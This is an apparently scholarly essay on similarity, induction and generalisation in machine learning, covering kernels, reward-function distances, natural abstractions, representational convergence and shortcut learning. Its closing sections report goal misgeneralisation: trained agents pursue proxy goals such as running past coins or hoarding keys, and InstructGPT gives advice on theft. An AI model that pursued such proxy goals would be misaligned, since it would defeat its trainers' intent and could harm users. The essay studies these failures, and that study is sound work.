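In the example of the ducks and hens, suppose a very simple model receives two numbers. The first is 1 for a duck and −1 for a hen, and the second is *c* for water in the background and −*c* for grass. The model outputs a weighted sum of the two, and a positive output means "duck". For a weighted sum, *K* is the product of the two cases' first numbers plus the product of their second numbers, so it is 1 − *c*² for a duck on a pond and a duck on grass. Suppose we then train the model, starting from weights of zero, to output 1 for ducks on ponds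 and −1 for hens on grass.

| Size of the background number (*c*) | *K* of duck on pond with itself | *K* of duck on pond with duck on grass | Output for duck on grass after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.6 (duck) |
| 2 | 5 | −3 | −0.6 (hen) |

Both versions of the model received the same information and label every training photograph correctly. They differ only in the units used for the background, yet one labels ducks on grass correctly and the other labels them as hens. Engineers often choose such units for convenience, without thinking of them as a claim about which things are similar.

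In a real network, *K* depends on the architecture. A network that applies the same small filter to every part of an image treats a shape in one corner much like the same shape in another. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed in 2018 that, for extremely wide networks under suitable conditions, *K* hardly changes during training, so the network's design determines it almost completely in advance. In networks of ordinary size, *K* changes during training, so it also depends on the training data.

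Engineers can also train a measure of similarity. Otsuka describes contrastive learning, in which a network learns to place the two examples in a "positive" pair close together and the two in a "negative" pair far apart. The choice of pairs largely determines which things the network treats as similar. If two crops of the same photograph count as a positive pair, and one crop shows a duck while the other shows mostly pond, training moves the network towards treating ducks and ponds as similar.

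*K* can be calculated exactly for a given network, unlike people's judgements. Researchers have also estimated similarity measures from the behaviour of agents trained in mazes. But *K* describes how the learner actually extends its training to new cases, which may differ from how its trainers want it to generalise.

### Training networks on human judgements

If people's sense of similarity carries over to new situations better than a network's does, training the network to match it might help. In 2023, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted the representation spaces of trained vision networks with a linear transformation fitted to human similarity judgements. The simple version made the networks worse at other tasks because it disturbed the fine distinctions they had learned. A version that changed the broad layout of the space but preserved each image's close neighbours improved learning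 from a few examples.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) later applied the idea on a larger scale. The researchers trained a "teacher" model to imitate human judgements, then fine-tuned leading vision models so that their spaces took on the teacher's structure. The teacher is useful because it can judge far more images than people can. The researchers wanted the models to respect several levels of abstraction at once, so that two breeds of dog are close together and a dog is still closer to a fish than to a lorry.

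The fine-tuned models matched people's answers better on a range of similarity tasks, including a new set of judgements at several levels of abstraction, and reproduced people's uncertainty better. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues report that the models also became more accurate on various machine-learning tasks and more robust on out-of-distribution images.

This is the best evidence so far that a deliberately chosen similarity measure can improve generalisation under a shift. But the case is favourable, because people also decide the correct labels for ordinary photographs, which gives an advantage to a model that groups objects as people do. There is less reason to expect a gain in tasks that people can't judge well by eye, such as predicting from a scan which tumours will respond to a drug. Goodman's suitcase example would lead one to expect the result stated in the title of *Context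 Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026), since a single fixed distance can't reproduce judgements that change with context.

### Similarity for a task

Another approach is to count two cases as alike when the same action is right in both, or when the same outcome follows. For someone who wants a drink, this groups the water with the red water and leaves out the acid. In 2004, Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup made the idea precise for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward that depends on its actions. Two situations are close on their measure if every available action brings nearly the same immediate reward in both and leads to situations that are themselves close. The distance between two corridors that lead to the same exit in the same number of steps is then zero, whatever colour their walls are.

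Judging similarity by outcomes gives a principled way to remove irrelevant detail, since the purpose determines which properties matter. Whether something has those properties does not depend on the purpose. Acid, for example, is unsafe to drink whatever purpose one chooses. But one has to know the outcomes first. A forager who counts mushrooms as alike when they have the same effect on her must find out whether an unfamiliar mushroom is poisonous before she can say which familiar ones it resembles. And if the coin in a game is always at the end of the level, a measure based on outcomes gives no reason to distinguish touching the coin from reaching the end, because the two have had the same outcome every time.

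### Distances between reward functions

A reward function expresses a goal by assigning a number to each step an agent can take. Comparing these numbers directly is a misleading way to judge how similar two goals are. Suppose one reward function gives a delivery robot 10 points for delivering a parcel. A second gives the same 10 points, but also adds a point for each metre the robot moves towards the address and subtracts one for each metre it moves away. If future points count as much as present ones, the extra points depend only on where the robot starts and finishes, so they give it no reason to prefer one route to another between the same two places. Researchers call such an addition potential shaping.

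*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores shaping. It first converts each reward function to a standard form, which is the same for all functions that differ only by shaping. It then calculates the correlation *ρ* between the two standard forms over a chosen set of steps, the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − *ρ*)/2), so it is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. Doubling all the rewards in a function also leaves the distance unchanged.

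In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues (2023) objected that EPIC does not account for how the environment responds to actions. EPIC can assign a large distance to two reward functions that differ only on steps the environment never allows. Their own family of distances uses the environment's transition probabilities, and a distance of zero means that two reward functions rank all policies (ways of behaving) in that environment identically. They also proved that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on regret, the amount an agent can lose on one reward function by optimising the other.

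Both methods compare goals only on the situations that the user supplies. For example, one reward function might give a point for touching the coin and another for reaching the end of the level. If 10 steps in every 1,000 do both, as in the training levels, and no other step does either, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. If the coin is elsewhere, so that 10 steps touch it and 10 different steps reach the end, the correlation is about −0.01 and the distance is about 0.71. These figures leave out the conversion to standard form, which would change the second distance somewhat. STARC has the same limitation, because its bounds apply to one environment and moving the coin creates another.

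The distances also require both reward functions in explicit form. Nobody writes down the goal a trained agent has learned to pursue, and it may differ from the reward the agent received in training. Even when both functions are known, a distance measures how much the difference between two goals matters for behaviour, but doesn't show which of them an agent is likely to learn.

### Testing the choice on a shift

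Each of these measures of similarity depends on prior choices, as Goodman would have expected. Someone using human judgements has to choose the judges and the questions. The contrast model needs a list of features, a network needs an architecture and a scale for its inputs, and similarity for a task needs a task and known outcomes. Each of these choices favours some concepts over others, so a similarity measure can't provide an independent reason to call a concept projectable.

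A measure can still be right or wrong about particular cases, and engineers can often find out which. They divide their data by source, such as hospital, country or year, then fit the system on some sources and compare candidate measures on another. A few labelled photographs of ducks on grass would show that *c* = 0.5 is better than *c* = 2, but no number of photographs of ducks on ponds would. Engineers can use the same test to choose an architecture, to set the weights in a contrast model, and to decide whether to train on human judgements, by comparing the same network before and after that training. For reward functions, experimenters can expand the coverage distribution to include levels where the coin has been moved, but only if they have thought of moving it.

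The test requires cases where the candidate measures give different answers, and the correct answers must be known. Hue and recoded hue give the same answers for everything examined before the switch date, so those cases can't be used to choose between them. For the ventilator patients, there was at first no agreed answer to score a measure against.

Passing the test supports a measure only for shifts like the one tested. Ilievski and colleagues note that there are no guarantees for out-of-distribution cases in general. An engineer who has tested a bird classifier on photographs of birds on grass and wants to use it in snow has to assume that snow will affect it roughly as grass did. This assumption is also a judgement of similarity, between the two shifts, and the engineer could test it only with photographs taken in snow.

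## Whether networks settle on the concepts people use

The choice of similarity measure would matter less if the structure of the world led any capable learner to roughly the same concepts. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. The case against it rests on experiments in which image classifiers predict well from features that people ignore or patterns that people cannot see.

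### Summaries that matter at a distance

Most details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away. The air in a room contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone deciding whether to wear a jumper needs to know only the temperature. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, most systems have a small summary like this, which covers nearly everything about them that matters elsewhere. The hypothesis also says that people's everyday concepts mostly correspond to such summaries, and that a wide variety of learners will find them too, because they are useful for prediction. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) argues that because babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing it.

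Wentworth and Lorell make part of this idea exact. A latent variable is a quantity, not directly observed, that a model uses to explain observations, such as the bias of a coin. It is a natural latent, relative to several parts of a system, if it meets two conditions. The mediation condition is that the parts are independent given the variable, so once you know its value, looking at one part tells you nothing more about another. The redundancy condition is that you can work out its value from any single part. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container approximately meets both conditions. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and given that temperature, the motions of the molecules in two well-separated chunks are nearly independent.

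In a simple example, half the bicycles in a set of photographs are red and half are blue, and we compare two patches of each bicycle's frame. Both patches show the bicycle's colour. Each patch also has a 50% chance of having a speck of mud, regardless of the colour and of whether the other patch has one.

| Variable | Makes the patches independent? | Recoverable from each patch? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the frame | Yes | Yes |
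| Colour, plus whether the first patch is muddy | Yes | No |
| Whether the photograph shows a bicycle (always true) | No | Yes |

Only the colour is a natural latent. Suppose Alice and Bob have models of these photographs that assign the same probability to every combination of patches, and each model uses a latent variable that meets the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure Bob's variable determines hers, whichever such variable he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

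In the exact case, the proof starts by holding Bob's variable at one value, which makes the two patches independent. The colour of the frame can still be worked out from either patch, and the two answers always match. Independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so each value of Bob's variable goes with a single colour. For the converse, Bob could use the entire first patch as his latent variable, because someone who knows it has nothing more to learn about that patch from the second. He could equally use the entire second patch. For Alice's variable to follow from his in both cases, it must be recoverable from each patch.

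The result still holds approximately when its conditions are slightly violated. Wentworth and Lorell imagine a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Someone who sees only the second batch can nearly always tell which side came up more often in the first. Their remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, on average, about which side it was.

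This theorem is about translating between models, and it is much weaker than the natural abstraction hypothesis. Many systems have no natural latent. When Bob's variable is the entire first patch, the theorem guarantees only that the colour can be computed from his pixels, not that he has a concept of colour. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems that can pass on little information, or that must cope with unreliable inputs, to represent natural latents often, but they offer this as an intuition, without proof.

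The theorem does not settle Goodman's riddle, because it assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. If the observations are two patches of a stone examined before *t*, the stone's colour is a natural latent. But among such stones, the green ones are exactly the grue ones and the blue ones are exactly the bleen ones, so "green or blue" and "grue or bleen" are the same variable. If the observations also include stones first examined after *t*, people who project "green" and people who project "grue" assign different probabilities to the observations, so the theorem no longer applies.

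Ordinary proxies raise a similar difficulty. The earlier photographs showed ducks on ponds and hens on grass. If the remaining details of bird and background are unrelated, a variable with the values "duck on pond" and "hen on grass" is natural relative to the bird and the background, but it doesn't distinguish the bird from the background. If the set also included plenty of ducks on grass, a learner could still recover the kind of bird from different parts of the bird, but no longer from the background. "Duck" may well be a more natural concept than "duck on pond" in the world as a whole, but a learner can benefit from this only if its data cover enough of the world.

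### Similar representations in different models

The main evidence that networks converge comes from comparing their representations, the lists of numbers they turn their inputs into. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality. The name compares images and texts to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things.

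Huh and colleagues compared vision networks with language models using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, they found the image's ten nearest neighbours in the vision network's space and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model's space. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share, counting an image and its own caption as the same item. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01. Better language models tended to score higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision networks with one another and found that those that solved more tasks had more similar representations.

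Their explanation is that fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, so broad training leaves less room for differences. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best solution, if there is one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. For an idealised world, they derive the shared representation. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. In the best solution, the similarity of observations *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

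log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ],

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together. It is zero if they occur together as often as chance would produce, and log 8 if they do so eight times as often. A network that learns from pictures and one that learns from text will arrive at the same similarities, provided that pictures and texts both preserve all the information about every event. Captions plainly don't, and Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions raised the score.

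Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours by tracking which colours appear near each other in images, and others from language models. All of them roughly match the layout of human colour perception. This supports Gärdenfors's view that hue is a natural dimension, although it can't rule out recoded hue.

Several papers in 2026 challenged the evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some common similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the representations are unrelated. One reason is that, for scores based on correlations between all the numbers in two representations, the level expected by chance grows with the networks' width, roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. The other is that deeper networks give more chances of a lucky match, because researchers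 usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples so that images were no longer paired with their own captions. They then repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers, and counted only similarity above the shuffled scores. Most of the growth in overall similarity then disappeared. Networks still shared nearest neighbours to a significant degree, but the distances to those neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local relationships, meaning which things are near which.

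You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that the local and overall scores in this comparison also differ in another way. The local score uses only the identity of the neighbours, while the overall scores use numerical distances. They designed an overall score that does not compare distances. For each representation, it joins all the examples into one network of links with the smallest possible total length, then counts how many links two representations share. After the same correction, this score was also robust and generally rose with model capacity. The trend flattened as they required the lengths of the shared links to match more closely, and the same happened for nearest neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) had earlier described the relationship between performance and similarity as limited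 to the nearest-neighbour score, so finding the same trend with a second measure strengthens the case for convergence.

Shepard's law implies that the lack of agreement on distances still matters for generalisation. Two models could represent the same animals as closest to a duck, yet extend what they learn about ducks to very different ranges of animals.

A more damaging result concerns the number of images. In a set of only 1,024, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so two models can match simply because the set contains no other cars. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the same test images and enlarged the collection searched for neighbours.

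| Neighbours compared | 1,024 image–text pairs | 15 million image–text pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

In a large collection, the vision network may match a car to another in the same pose, while the language model matches it to a caption about the same make. The two still agree on broad categories, and their scores stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues compared neighbourhoods that made up one per cent of the collection. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data, such as two vision networks, kept their agreement as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues also found that the advantage of stronger language models levels off for recent ones.

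These results refute, or at least remove most of the support for, the strong claim that networks are converging on a single representation. They weaken the natural abstraction hypothesis less, because it requires different learners to share concepts such as "car", but not to arrange individual cars in the same way. But engineers often need finer distinctions, such as between a tumour and a harmless shadow, and broad agreement between networks gives little assurance about those.

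It is also unclear what the shared representations represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the hypothesis with the disjunction problem in philosophy. Suppose a network enters some internal state whenever it receives a picture of a duck or of an empty pond. Something has to make that state a sometimes mistaken representation of ducks rather than an accurate representation of "duck or pond". Agreement between networks can't settle which it is, because two networks trained on the same photographs could share the same spurious correlation. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that developers often aim for human-like systems and choose designs that suit the available hardware. Convergence among such systems is weaker evidence about the world than convergence among independent ones would be.

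### Features that are easy to extract

Image classifiers have often settled on concepts that people would reject. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues grouped many such cases under the term "shortcut learning", in which a network relies on a rule that works on the training data and on similar data but fails elsewhere. For example, classifiers trained on ImageNet relied mainly on texture, whereas people classify solid objects by shape. Such a network may mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because the cat's skin is wrinkled.

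One might suppose that networks use shortcuts simply because the shortcuts predict the labels best. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, tested this by varying two properties separately. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In their artificial data, each case has a core feature *z*c and a shortcut feature *z*s, both of them numbers whose sign indicates the label. The network receives 100 inputs formed by

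*x* = *α*s *z*s *w*s + *α*c *z*c *w*c,

where *w*s and *w*c are fixed random directions. Increasing *α*s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without making it any more accurate.

Hermann and colleagues trained networks on 3,200 cases with two features, a core feature and a shortcut. The sign of the core feature indicated the correct class in 90 per cent of cases, and the sign of the shortcut did so in 90 per cent or fewer. The researchers then tested the networks on 900 combinations of the two features, including some in which the signs disagreed. Some reliance on the shortcut is justified when both features carry information, so they compared each network's reliance on it with that of the statistically best classifier.

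When the shortcut and the core feature were equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. With a shortcut 64 times as large as the core feature and right 85 per cent of the time, deeper networks relied on the shortcut more than shallower ones did. Linear networks showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to produce it. A preference for sparse hypotheses would not have prevented the bias, because each rule depends on one underlying feature.

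The result for linear networks differs from the duck and hen example because the data are different. In that example, from the previous section, the scale of the background number decided a linear model's answer. The bird and the background always coincided, so many pairs of weights fitted perfectly. In the data of Hermann and colleagues, each feature is sometimes wrong, which is enough to determine a linear model's best weights at any scale. Hermann and colleagues also used the kernel *K* to analyse very wide two-layer networks. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that networks with a common kind of non-linear unit have the bias and linear networks do not.

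They then repeated the experiment with images of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour represented one feature. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less accurate guide. This may explain why classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the animal.

The two properties are harder to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises as its correlation with the true label rises. The measure can also miss a shortcut that the network learns later than another. But Hermann and colleagues controlled both properties directly in their experiments. Their results count against any simple version of convergence, because the networks settled on the feature that was easier to extract even though the data favoured the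 core feature.

### Patterns people cannot see

Some of the features that classifiers use are invisible to people. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network give a wrong answer. In the best-known case, a classifier labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence after researchers added a pattern too faint for people to see. Alterations designed for one network often cause errors in other networks too, and even produce the same wrong label. This counts against researchers' early explanation that such errors came from overfitting, the learning of accidental details of one training set.

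An experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), discussed in Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), offers an explanation. The researchers altered training images imperceptibly so that a classifier gave them different labels, then used those labels to train a new classifier. To a person, the images looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat", for example. The new classifier, trained only on these images, still classified ordinary photographs well. The invisible patterns added to the dog images must therefore also occur in ordinary photographs of cats and help to predict the label. Networks trained on images with such patterns removed were harder to fool but less accurate.

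Buckner sees this as a deeper version of Goodman's riddle. Quine's appeal to an evolved sense of similarity gives people a reason to trust "green", but it doesn't show that every predicate outside that sense is unprojectable. A network might have found projectable predicates that people can't perceive. Buckner compares such a network to birds that have a fourth type of colour receptor and can see striking patterns in plumage that looks plain to us. He also speculates that AlphaFold, a network that predicted protein shapes better than earlier methods, may owe its success to features of this kind.

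The patterns might instead be artefacts that the processing method introduces, which can still be useful for prediction. A lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the light came from, though nothing in the scene has its shape. Buckner's own example is a forest on his cycling route in Germany, where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a visual migraine. The shimmering arc he saw was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

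He proposes to tell the two apart by looking for the same feature with many methods, and by checking whether changing the feature changes anything else. Interventions seem the better test. Painting a roof white changes how much heat it absorbs, but treating the migraine would not have changed the forest. Agreement between methods is persuasive only if the methods are independent. Image networks often have similar designs and training data, so an artefact of the shared design could appear in all of them.

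Adversarial examples carry over from one network to another, which also complicates the argument from convergence. Their transfer suggests that different networks learn the same features, but ones that people don't use. Some of these features are less alien than others, though. Buckner describes experiments from 2019 in which people were shown nonsense images that had fooled classifiers and could guess the machine's label well above chance for most of them.

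Whether a network's features are alien features or artefacts matters less for a photograph classifier than it does in science. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues showed that the invisible patterns are projectable to further ordinary photographs. They fail on photographs altered so that the pattern no longer matches the animal. The trainers want the label to follow the animal, so the pattern is a proxy even if it is a real property of cats. In protein folding, people have no judgement of their own for the network to match, and a feature they can't understand may be the best one available.

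### Representing a concept and acting on it

Similar representations in two networks are evidence about what the networks do only if both use them in similar ways. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether recent models do. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's internal space that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a single rotation to map one model's directions onto another's, using some of the words, and tested it on others.

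In one test, researchers took the difference between a language model's directions for two objects, such as "elephant" and "dog", and rotated it into the visual part of Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. They then added it to the model's representation of one half of a picture that had a dog in each half. Across four language models and 24 pairs of objects, Qwen3-VL-2B named the new object in that half, and only there, in 92 per cent of tests, compared with 0.05 per cent without the added direction.

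Qwen3-VL had learned from images together with text, which may account for much of the agreement, so Murphy and Brostow also tested 19 image classifiers that had never received text. Directions from language models still raised the score of the right class in these classifiers, and the reverse transfer worked too, in all 437 pairings. But the effect was only 20 to 23 per cent of that produced by the receiving model's own direction, and about two-thirds of it raised the scores of closely related classes equally. This fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that vision and language share broad categories more than fine ones.

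Networks with similar representations did not always use them in similar ways. The DINOv2 networks, one of which Koepke and colleagues used in their comparison, have internal states that partly match those of language models. When Murphy and Brostow attached a simple classifier to them and compared the directions that move the output, they found no sign of a match. This is not very surprising, because these networks had not learned to name anything. Koepke and colleagues also cite work in which networks behave alike although their internal representations differ.

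Even if the directions matched perfectly, we wouldn't know which concept a system relies on when two conflict. Adding the "elephant" direction shows that the model can use that concept when forced to, but not whether it would rely on the animal or the background without that intervention if the two indicated different answers.

Shortcuts in small classifiers are also poor evidence that a large model trained on photographs from all over the web lacks the concept "duck". Most of the networks in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues learned one narrow task from one set of examples, so representing the core feature well would have helped them little if the shortcut was nearly as good. The large model's training photographs show ducks on grass, in water and on dinner plates, so it probably represents the bird separately from its surroundings.

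They are better evidence about what happens when engineers fine-tune the large model on a narrow set of photographs in which every duck is on a pond. The model already has concepts for both the bird and the water, and either one fits the new labels. Its earlier training may have made the bird easier to extract, in which case the preference for available features that caused the small networks' errors would help the large model classify by the bird, as the engineers intend. If the water is easier to extract, the model may label ducks on grass as hens even though it still represents them as ducks.

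## Agents that keep their skills and pursue the wrong goal

A classifier that relies on water to recognise ducks will give a duck on grass one wrong label. An agent takes many actions in a row, so if it has learned a proxy for what its trainers wanted, it can use all its other skills to bring about the wrong result.

### How training on reward produces a goal

In reinforcement learning, a policy picks an action for each observation. The training algorithm lets the policy act, compares the reward with an estimate made beforehand, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions that did better than expected more likely. The reward function affects the policy only through these adjustments, which stop when training ends. Saying that the trained policy has a goal means that its actions reliably lead to some outcome across many situations.

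Suppose a game gives 10 points for touching a coin, and the coin is at the far right end of every training level. If the designers had instead given 10 points for reaching that spot, every attempt would have earned the same points at the same moment, and the algorithm, started from the same random seed, would have produced the same policy. The reward on these levels therefore can't determine whether the policy will seek coins or the ends of levels. As with green and grue, that depends on the learner's inductive bias.

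### Three games with one change

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations of this failure in trained agents. The researchers adapted games from Procgen, a collection that generates new levels automatically so that agents can't succeed by memorising a few. The agents saw only the screen pixels and typically trained on 100,000 levels. The researchers then changed one thing about the levels.

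| Game | Reward | Training levels | Test levels | Usual behaviour at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 10 points for the coin | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Runs past the coin to the end |
| Maze | Reaching the cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Goes to the upper right corner |
| Keys and chests | Each chest opened | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collects all the keys before opening the last chests |

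In CoinRun, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles on its way to the end. Langosco and colleagues compared how often it reached the end without the coin with how often an agent would do so if the coin were invisible. The agent missed the visible coin less often, so it may not have ignored the coin completely. But Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and their agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not.

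The failure became much rarer when just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and larger shares reduced it further. On those levels, running to the end no longer guaranteed points. Shah and colleagues instead trained an agent with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and it went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

The maze agent was harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and enlarged that region in steps. Results on fully random mazes improved, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which surprised them somewhat. Going to the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese, which may partly explain this. It can't be the whole explanation, because the end of a CoinRun level is also close to any coin in its last fifth.

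In another maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to get there. The training reward favours neither choice, so this is a failure only if the trainers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things. The result still shows that this agent was biased towards colour over shape.

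In the third game, opening a chest uses up a key. With three keys and six chests, the agent needs every key. With six keys and three chests, half the keys are useless, and fetching them delays the reward. The agent fetched them anyway, and sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only show what it is carrying. The game never gave points for keys, but Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect them partly because picking up a key happens more often than opening a chest. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found the proxy hard to state exactly when testing a remedy. It measured how many keys the agent carried, since more than three were useless on its test levels.

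### Failures of capability and failures of goal

An agent can also do badly in a new environment because its skills break down. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by comparing two explanations of the path an agent takes. One is that it came from an "agent", which steers towards some goal. The other is that it came from a "device", which has fixed reactions to what it observes. For a path *τ*, they define

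*p*agent(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*), summed over possible reward functions *R*,

*p*device(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *d*) *η*(*d*), summed over possible devices *d*.

Here *η* is the weight that each reward function or device has before anyone sees the path. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if, in the new environment, it earns little reward and *p*agent is greater than *p*device on average over its paths.

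They tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using four kinds of scripted path. In the two middle columns, a lower number means the explanation makes the path more probable.

| Scripted path | −log *p*agent | −log *p*device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
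| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition gives the expected answer each time, but the researchers designed the paths to be clear cases. They acknowledge that the sums soon become intractable in larger environments and that it is hard to choose useful weights for the possible goals. In the video games, they judged the agents' goals from how the agents behaved.

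Whether an agent fails through incompetence or by pursuing the wrong goal affects which remedies will work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using learned models of its environment and of reward. A more accurate model of the environment should prevent incompetent mistakes. But if the reward model is biased, the same improvement can make matters worse, because the agent then pursues the wrong goal more competently.

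### A definition based on behaviour

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation applies to any learning system, including those trained without reward. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a new prompt or brief further training, would make it do the task well. They call this definition of capability provisional. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

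This definition is narrower than Langosco and colleagues' in one respect. Suppose an agent should collect only red coins, but its camera shows no colour. It expertly collects coins of every colour and earns little reward. This could count as goal misgeneralisation under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but not under Shah and colleagues', because no amount of tuning would let the agent pick out the red coins.

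In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated landscape full of obstacles. It gained reward for a correct sphere and lost reward for a wrong one. During training, a partner often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then introduced a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this one too and scored far worse than it would have by moving randomly, although its observations included the reward it was losing. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. Nobody had designed the training to teach following, but the agent had also trained to predict its partner's position, which may have made the partner easier to follow.

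The other example uses Gopher, an early large language model. The prompt contained ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6, each with exactly two unknown letters. In each example, the model asked the user for both values and then gave the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the user asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, and answered 8 only after the user had told it. All ten examples fit the rule "ask at least one question, then answer", although the prompt also contained an instruction to give the result once all the values are known, which should have excluded that rule. This shows that ambiguous examples can cause the failure without any reward, but it is poor evidence about how later models handle such sums.

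### When the reward itself is wrong

Trainers can also get an unwanted goal by rewarding the wrong thing. Suppose the designers of CoinRun wanted the agent to collect coins but gave the points for reaching the end. An agent that ran past a coin to the end would earn full points, and the designers would need to correct the reward function. If the points are for the coin, the same run earns nothing, and the failure is goal misgeneralisation because the reward function is correct. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by how the agent scores on the reward it was trained with. An agent that exploits a badly specified reward scores well, whereas one that misgeneralises scores poorly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both problems if its trainers specify a goal imperfectly and it then generalises badly.

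Goal misgeneralisation is harder to distinguish from a faulty reward when the reward comes from people's judgements. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that few of its training questions were harmful, so the goal "give an informative answer" fitted the training as well as the intended goal did. But the people rating its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first. If they would have preferred the advice on stealing, the reward was faulty. One of the model's developers guessed that the raters would have disagreed, and Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

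### Goal-environment ambiguity

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines when training fails to separate two goals. Let *U* be the reward used in training and *V* some other reward. Training is ambiguous between them if, under every training distribution, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. *V* diverges substantially from *U* if, under some distribution, every policy optimal for *V* does very badly on *U*.

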